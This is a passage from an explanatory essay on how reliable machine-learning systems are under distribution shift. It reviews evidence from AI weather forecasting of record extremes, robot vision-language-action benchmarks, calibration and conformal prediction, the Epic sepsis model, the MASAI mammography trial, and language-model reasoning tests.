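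### Record heat, cold and wind

Single events are easy to pick to suit an argument. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, looked at all the records in a year instead. For each place and calendar month, they counted any value beyond the extremes of 1979 to 2017 as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. (One heatwave can account for thousands, because the researchers counted neighbouring points on the grid separately.)

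Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi, a Chinese model, forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and those two and Pangu-Weather all forecast wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at nearly every range, especially in the first few days. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The models also predicted too few records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found the same pattern in data for 2018 and compare it to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

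In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising the squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Thursday will reach 40°C, a record, and an 80% chance that it will reach 34°C. The average is 35.2°C, so a model that estimates these odds perfectly but reports only the average will never forecast a record. A single run of an equally good physical model will forecast a record in 20% of such cases, which is the right frequency. Averaging alone may therefore explain the shortage of records in the learned forecasts.

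The objection does not explain away the larger errors. On the days that do reach 40°C, the averaging model is 4.8°C too low. The single run is exactly right a fifth of the time and 6°C too low otherwise, so its average error is also 4.8°C. Its root mean square error, the measure that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues used, is larger than the averaging model's, at about 5.4°C. So if both models' forecasts reflected the same odds, the averaging model would have had the smaller root mean square error. HRES was still more accurate on records, which suggests either that it had better information about those days or that the scoring data favoured it. The second is possible because the researchers scored HRES against ECMWF's own operational estimates of the weather, which come from the same physical system.

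The stronger part of the reply is a direct test of learned models that produce probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat records over land in 2022, using the ensemble both as issued and after a simple statistical correction of its usual errors. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

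| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models also gave sensible probabilities. WeatherNext 2 predicted about as many records as occurred, while the physical ensemble predicted only a little over two-thirds of that number. This counts against a general version of premise (4), since the older method gave the poorer warning here.

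These results depend on which data are taken as the truth. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates contain about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. The table uses the operational estimates. When ERA5 was used instead, the results were mixed, and the physical ensemble did better on some measures. The learned models did better again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 improving the Brier score for records by 10% or 19%, depending on the time of day.

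The physical ensemble was also not the strongest physical model available for comparison. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES had a much lower error on records than the ensemble's average, and ECMWF has since increased the ensemble's resolution. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they say their results do not rule out a problem with extrapolation. According to Physics World, the team behind the earlier study is now testing probabilistic models in the same way.

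I think the two studies of records conflict less with the cyclone experiment than they seem to.

A record temperature in one place is often ordinary somewhere else. A model may therefore be able to forecast unprecedented heat in Siberia using what it learned from warmer regions, just as FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after learning from those in another. Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data worldwide, so the model had no examples from any region to learn from.

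Cyclones are still the harder case for the newer models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic models on 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physical ensemble. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The models may have failed to extrapolate, but they may also have learned this error from ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds.

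Messori and colleagues conclude that physical models still forecast records better than learned models do, although their formal review leaves out preprints such as the one by Wessel's team. They also find that combining physical and learned models gives some of the largest and most consistent gains. The corrected ensemble in the table is a simple combination of this kind, and it missed no more records than the learned models did.

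Another remedy is to add a physical law to the network, but the cyclone experiment gives a reason for caution. In a real cyclone, the pressure and wind are in a certain balance. FourCastNet's forecasts broke that balance near the centre of the storm about as badly with strong cyclones in the training data as without them. The failure therefore seems to have been caused by the missing examples rather than the missing law.

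### Robots that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Many of these models also take in the positions of the robot's joints. The model outputs the next small movement of the arm and gripper, then repeats the process with new camera images. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then use demonstrations to train it to reproduce the demonstrated movements.

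LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for such robots, and by 2025 several models succeeded at more than 95% of them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | The same without a wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
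| Camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Different lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Different background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some were larger than that. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person could still do the task from such a view but would notice the difference at once.

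A wrist camera helped a great deal when the main camera moved, because it travels with the gripper and its view of a nearby object stays much the same. Adding objects to the table hurt most models' performance only a little. Moving the target object hurt it much more, which suggests that the models had partly learned to reach for a location instead of the object itself.

The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, its success fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task. In the training data, the model could usually infer the task from the scene and ignore the words. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the hospital markings on the X-rays, and the test with reworded instructions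 did not reveal it.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly concludes that scores above 90% on the standard tasks "largely reflect rote memorization". According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO tests change the objects, their positions, the wording and the task itself, with 200 trials for each kind of change in each group of tasks.

Training on more varied data recovered some of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 new demonstrations with the same kinds of variation and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The moved cameras were now within the training distribution, like the drawings added to CLIP's training data.

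### What newer robots can do

The results have improved quickly. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, on 80.03% of the 10,030 changed ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the standard tasks and 87.8% on the changed ones, up from OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6% the year before. It also reports 96.2% when the arm started in a new pose, a change that had made nearly every model fail in 2025. That failure evidently came from the design of those models, not from learning itself. But developers have had a year to compare designs on this test, so some of the progress may be specific to it.

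Changes in camera position remain difficult. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 98.3% under different lighting but 69.7% with a moved camera, though even the lower score was better than those of the models it was compared with. It expresses movements relative to what the camera sees instead of in fixed coordinates, because in fixed coordinates the same intention can require very different numbers. *ΔWAM* likewise says that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

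All of these figures come from simulation. The best-known field results are from the American company Physical Intelligence, which tested its model π0.5 in unfamiliar homes (*π0.5*, 2025). An unfamiliar home has new rooms, furniture and objects all at once, so success there is stronger evidence of practical use than any score on LIBERO. But when a robot carries its own cameras, a new home may not test a change in camera viewpoint, which does the most harm in simulation. The field and simulation results are compatible, since π0.5 also scored about 86% on LIBERO-Plus, close to the best result.

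### Which kinds of novelty cause failure

The cyclone experiment shows that a learned system can fail on new combinations of familiar values, as well as on new values. After the researchers removed the strong tropical cyclones, the training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in the winter storms of cooler latitudes. It also covered the tropics, but the model failed when such low pressure occurred there. Winter storms get their energy from differences in temperature between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture, so pressure and wind develop differently in the two. A strong cyclone in another ocean was a useful example because it had developed by the same process as the cyclones that were removed.

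Something similar may explain the robots' results. A new background leaves the correct movement unchanged, so a model that has learned to ignore the background needs to learn nothing more. Moving the camera changes how positions in the picture correspond to positions on the table, and training with one fixed camera doesn't require the model to learn any other correspondence. Fei and colleagues also found that success under two changes at once was lower than the separate results would predict, so a robot that passes each test separately may fail in a room that is both darker and seen from a new angle.

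For premise (3), this means engineers can sometimes predict which kinds of new input a model will handle badly, but not from an ordinary test score. They can remove a class of examples from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on that class. Sun's team needed 25 training runs of about a week each on four processors, and the same experiment with a newer weather model would take far more computing.

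## Reliability and trustworthiness

Engineers can hide a class of examples and retrain a model to find out in advance what it will handle badly. This does not help a nurse who must decide whether to act on a single prediction. According to premise (4), she will get no dependable warning when the system's performance falls. The evidence so far is divided. Inception v3's confidence was higher for the altered photograph of the Alps than for the original, but WeatherNext 2 gave sensible probabilities for record heat.

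### Average accuracy and the single case

In a policy report, the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, writes that complex machine-learning models "do not provide guarantees on their performance; they are unreliable". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a system without a guarantee may still be reliable. Its users, however, lack a good reason to expect it to work.

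Accuracy is the share of right answers on a set of examples. Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated period and under stated conditions. A classifier with 97% accuracy and independent errors has less than a 5% chance of classifying 100 cases without a mistake ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). That hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it rules out any job where one mistake is a disaster. A system is trustworthy for a given use if there is enough evidence to justify relying on it, so a perfectly reliable system that nobody has tested is not yet trustworthy.

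Launchbury complained that second-wave systems are impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases. That is partly true of anything that makes mistakes, including doctors. The complaint is stronger if it means that users can't tell which answers to check. DARPA has not given up on such systems. The Department of War reported that Matt Turek, a deputy director of the office Launchbury once headed, said about 70% of the agency's programmes used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. He called trustworthy AI an important goal, particularly for life-or-death recommendations to soldiers.

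### Calibration

An image classifier usually gives a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and engineers read the highest as its confidence. The classifier is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, engineers group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right on familiar data | Right after a shift |
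|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 61% | 45% |
| 80% | 300 | 79% | 58% |
| 95% | 500 | 94% | 76% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Overall accuracy falls from 83% on familiar data to 64% after the shift, but average confidence is still 83.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 1 percentage point to 19. If confidence had fallen too, the user would at least have known to check more of the answers.

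Engineers can correct poor calibration on familiar data quite easily, for instance by rescaling the network's outputs with a single number chosen on held-out examples. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this and other methods still work when the data change. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew, and rescaling by a number chosen on familiar data was not enough. Methods that average the predictions of several models did surprisingly well. One likely reason is that separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar data and differ on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour's fifty copies did, so averaging them lowers confidence where they disagree.

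Newer results vary with the task. A widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did less well than WeatherNext 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report calibration errors of 0.05 to 0.07 at hospitals around Boston. Only 1.2% to 2.9% of the hospital visits involved sepsis, depending on the definition, so the typical error was larger than the average risk. Good calibration is also of little use unless the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that gave every patient the average risk would have almost no calibration error, but it couldn't identify which patients were more likely to have sepsis.

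### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection, another possible warning, tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. A detector gives each input a score, such as its distance from the nearest training examples in the network's last hidden layer, or how much several networks disagree about it. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the case to a person.

The threshold sets a trade between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the next 10,000 X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner, and that the detector performs as follows at two thresholds:

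| Threshold | Familiar X-rays flagged | Unfamiliar X-rays flagged | Unfamiliar X-rays missed | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 495 (5%) | 60 | 40 | 11% |
| Low | 2,970 (30%) | 90 | 10 | 3% |

Both settings have serious drawbacks. At the high threshold, the hospital misses 40 of the unfamiliar X-rays. At the low threshold, its radiologists must review almost a third of all X-rays, and nearly all of those are false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as unfamiliar inputs become rarer.

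A photograph of a cat sent to an X-ray network by mistake is easy to flag, because its score will be far from that of any X-ray. Inputs that resemble the training data, such as an X-ray from a slightly different scanner, are harder to flag. Their scores overlap with those of familiar X-rays, so no threshold separates the two groups. Training can increase the overlap because it rewards a network only for keeping the differences that help predict the label. Two X-rays that differ in some important new way may therefore look identical by the last hidden layer. If the right answer changes while the input stays the same, as with the newsletter that a new user wants, a detector that checks only inputs cannot detect the change.

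*Trust Issues* (2020) tested this on medical records, using groups of patients that a hospital might encounter. Almost none of the detection methods identified these patients convincingly. Even a perfect detector would only partly solve the nurse's problem, because networks handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some familiar ones wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, and mathematically guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least as often as the user requires. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated. For example, the user of a classifier that gives probabilities for cat, dog and fox might require the set to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time.

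1. Collect some labelled pictures that played no part in training, in this case nine.
2. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90.
4. Take the eighth smallest, 0.60, because eight is 80% of ten (the nine pictures plus the new one).
5. For a new picture, include every label whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

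A picture that the classifier rates 95% cat gets the set {cat}. One that it rates 50% cat, 45% fox and 5% dog gets {cat, fox}, and the larger set shows the user that the prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee requires the ten pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new picture's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It is among the eight lowest with probability 8/10, and whenever it is, the correct label is in the set. With $n$ labelled examples and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the same argument uses the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and gives

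$$P\big(\text{the set contains the correct label}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee is still an average over patients. If one patient in twenty has a rare condition, sets that contain the right diagnosis for only 33% of those patients and 93% of the others meet a 90% target exactly. DARPA's objection about individual cases therefore also applies to the guarantee.

The guarantee also fails when the new data are not exchangeable with the labelled examples. If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can restore the guarantee by weighting the labelled examples to match the new mix. To do this, they have to know or estimate the new proportions and have some labelled examples of every kind of input.

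An adaptive version needs no assumption about the shift, but it does need to learn the right answer after each prediction. It adjusts the permitted error rate as it goes:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the permitted rate $\alpha_t$, which makes later sets larger. If we add up the adjustments over $T$ steps, all the values of $\alpha_t$ cancel except the first and the last. These differ by at most $1 + \gamma$, because the permitted rate can't drift far below zero or above one. Once it falls to zero, the method includes every label and cannot miss. Once it reaches one, the method includes no labels and must miss. The long-run error rate is therefore within $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and 1,000 predictions,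 that is 2.1 percentage points, even if someone chose the data to make the method fail.

This result is strong, but it only covers the long run. A hospital could have a terrible week after changing its scanner and make up for it on average with months of sets too large to be useful. The hospital would also need prompt diagnoses for the system to learn from. Premise (4) is therefore too strong as a general claim. Engineers can supply some dependable warnings if they know how the conditions have changed or keep collecting correct answers under the new ones, though many users can do neither.

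### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half the country's patients, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The model was a logistic regression, which calculates the score from a weighted sum of facts about the patient. It belongs to the second generation because it learned its weights from data, but it was not a neural network, so its problems were not caused by depth.

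Epic had developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC, the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks, of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of the original data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model gave alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one in every 38 patients flagged.

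Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to "cast a wide net", and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

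The point about the 183 patients is fair if staff would still have been reading the alerts. The point about the threshold is weak because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

### Timing, labels and hospitals

Michigan changed both the hospital and the test, so the fall in accuracy is not a plain case of premise (3), in which a model becomes less accurate at a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis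 and its onset differently.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters by changing only which of the model's predictions they counted. They used data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
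|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the model did no better than picking patients at random. It looked excellent in the top row at the same hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This is a shortcut, like relying on chest tubes in X-rays, and testing at more hospitals would not necessarily reveal it.

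Part of the fall came from the difficulty of making predictions early in a stay, when the records contain less. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used measurements such as pulse and temperature. When they excluded predictions made after signs of treatment, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that rough measure, the harder task accounted for about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' decisions accounted for the other 0.06.

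Distribution shift also affected the model's performance. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the original model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model at four health systems with the same sepsis definition and timing rule, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

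Timing changed the AUC by 0.25 or more within one hospital, and the choice of health system changed it by up to 0.19 under one rule. Either effect is about large enough to account for the original gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Rescoring the patients from Epic's own development data by Michigan's rules would show how much each effect contributed, but nobody seems to have done this. The figures do rule out the simple explanation that a sound model failed because it was used on unfamiliar patients, since the model was not sound for early warning to begin with.

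### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, takes a clinical definition of sepsis as its label, and lets each hospital adjust it to the hospital's own past patients. The 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at sites that had all made this adjustment beforehand.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Predictions per patient (median) |
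|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 93 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 83 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 16 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 11 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. A better label and better inputs repaired much of the fault, without a move to a different kind of AI. The repair may not be complete, though. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

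The same score still means different things in different places. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a Michigan doctor who used Cleveland's threshold of 35 would miss more of them. The evaluation also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so any claim about the model's reliability has to state that they were excluded.

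A high AUC can also overstate how well a model works in daily use. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The common method, which uses each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to relieve overworked staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

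Tuttle and colleagues argue that the common method overstates the model's performance because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have fewer chances to set off a false alarm. This may explain some of the variation in the table, where the highest AUCs come from the health systems with the fewest predictions per patient. Local adjustment may also matter. The locally trained model in Boston had an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions, although the methods differed.

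By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether either version saves lives. They advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. A hospital can do this by running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, as both Boston teams did. A silent run costs far less than a trial and lets the hospital check the scores against its own patients' outcomes, but it does not show how staff will respond to the alerts.

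### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial system. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, so, unlike the sepsis model, it is a deep-learning system. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see what the software had found.

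The researchers first assessed safety, using results from the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. In a later analysis, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

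Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the same paper describes as a sign of real benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next appointment. In the latest results, this number was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

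Studies without randomisation also found increases in detection, of 17% and 18%. They are weaker evidence, because women whose radiologists use AI may differ from those whose radiologists don't.

Transpara still makes mistakes that nobody can predict case by case, so it remains "individually unreliable" in Launchbury's sense. Radiologists make such mistakes too. In the German programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram, screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing which patients will respond, because trials show a benefit on average. A screening programme has to choose one way of reading mammograms for everyone, so average performance is the right basis for its choice.

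The two cases differ in how the systems were tested. The Swedish researchers compared patients whose doctors had Transpara with patients whose doctors did not, in the setting where doctors would use it, and followed both groups long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed in each. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the sepsis model before independent researchers checked whether its alerts came before the doctors' own suspicions. A higher AUC is not what separates the cases, since the sepsis model scored 0.87 when researchers counted all its predictions. Nobody had to explain how Transpara works or rely on it to recognise unfamiliar mammograms, because a radiologist still read every one.

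A trial tests one version of a system in one setting. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the company has since released others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). Its AUC of 0.928 was close to the 0.925 reported for a network trained on the Norwegian programme's own data, so there is little sign that training elsewhere made it less accurate. These results make it reasonable to expect the trial's result to hold for the new version in Norway, although a retrospective comparison cannot show how radiologists there would work with it.

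## Language models and the reply from scale

Transpara and the pneumonia networks each learned one task from one kind of image, so inputs unlike their training data are easy to find. Large language models learn from a substantial part of the public web, so their makers can reply to premises (2) and (3) in a way that the makers of an X-ray network can't.

The reply has two parts. The first is that a model trained on enough varied text will seldom receive truly new input. The same remedy worked for CLIP, whose training data included drawings, and language models apply it to nearly every subject people write about.

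The other part is reasoning. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Developers call these reasoning models.

Broad training data alone can't be enough, because familiar things combine in too many ways for any dataset to include them all. But a model that can split a new problem into familiar steps doesn't need to have seen those steps combined before. Much of the dispute is about whether language models can do this.

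### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a standard test of school arithmetic problems. Because the questions are public, a model may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also wrote versions with one or two added clauses that change the calculation, and versions with an added clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 25 models tested.

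| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered scores less than the paper's reputation suggests. With only 100 original questions, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is almost 14 points, so even Gemma's fall from 87% to 79% lies within it. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. Chance could also account for a result they stress, that Gemma's scores on the 50 sets of new questions differed by more than 12 points. A model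 with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4 points between sets of 100, and Gemma's was 3.

The longer problems are better evidence because they combine familiar operations in new ways. Adding two clauses cut the scores of the two small models by about half, but GPT-4o lost only 7 points and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost none. The weakness was therefore specific to certain models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate steps from their training data, but this claim is now hard to defend for language models in general. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

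The irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so using every number is a shortcut that works in training but fails here. Some of the other errors are debatable. One question was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview left the donated items out of the sum, and a person who wondered why the question mentioned them might do the same.

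Even so, o1-preview's fall from 93% to 77% shows that an early reasoning model still had this fault. Because the templates have been public for some time, a high score on them today would not prove that newer models are free of it, so a fair test would need new templates.

### Familiar operations in a new order

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on an artificial task. The models had to transform short strings of letters in two steps and write out the result of each. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

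When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got 100% of the full solutions exactly right. The researchers then trained the models on three pairs (changing the letters twice, changing then rotating, and rotating then changing) and tested them on the fourth, rotating twice. The models got 0.01% right, although the training had included both operations. In the training data, a change of letters always followed a rotation in the first step. Zhao and colleagues report that the models imitated the most similar sequence they had seen, as one would expect of a shortcut.

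Another test used two operations that give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every chain of thought wrong, because they wrote the steps in the order they had learned. Anyone who read the steps to check the answer would have been checking the wrong calculation.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. But they generally learned an operation missing from their original training quickly, after further training in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples were of that kind.

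Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss in a new setting. Like Ben-David's, it adds a penalty for the difference between the old and new distributions. If no test question could have occurred in training, that penalty is twice the worst possible loss, so the bound is compatible with both complete success and complete failure.

The experiment shows that writing out steps does not by itself let a network combine operations in new ways. It is weaker evidence about scale, because these models had learned from only three pairs of operations, and the reply from scale depends on varied training data. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that had already learned from broad data, and found similar trends. Companies that train a general model further on one narrow task may therefore see the same failure. The result doesn't show how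 the same model would do before the narrow training if a user explained the two operations.

### Puzzles that get longer

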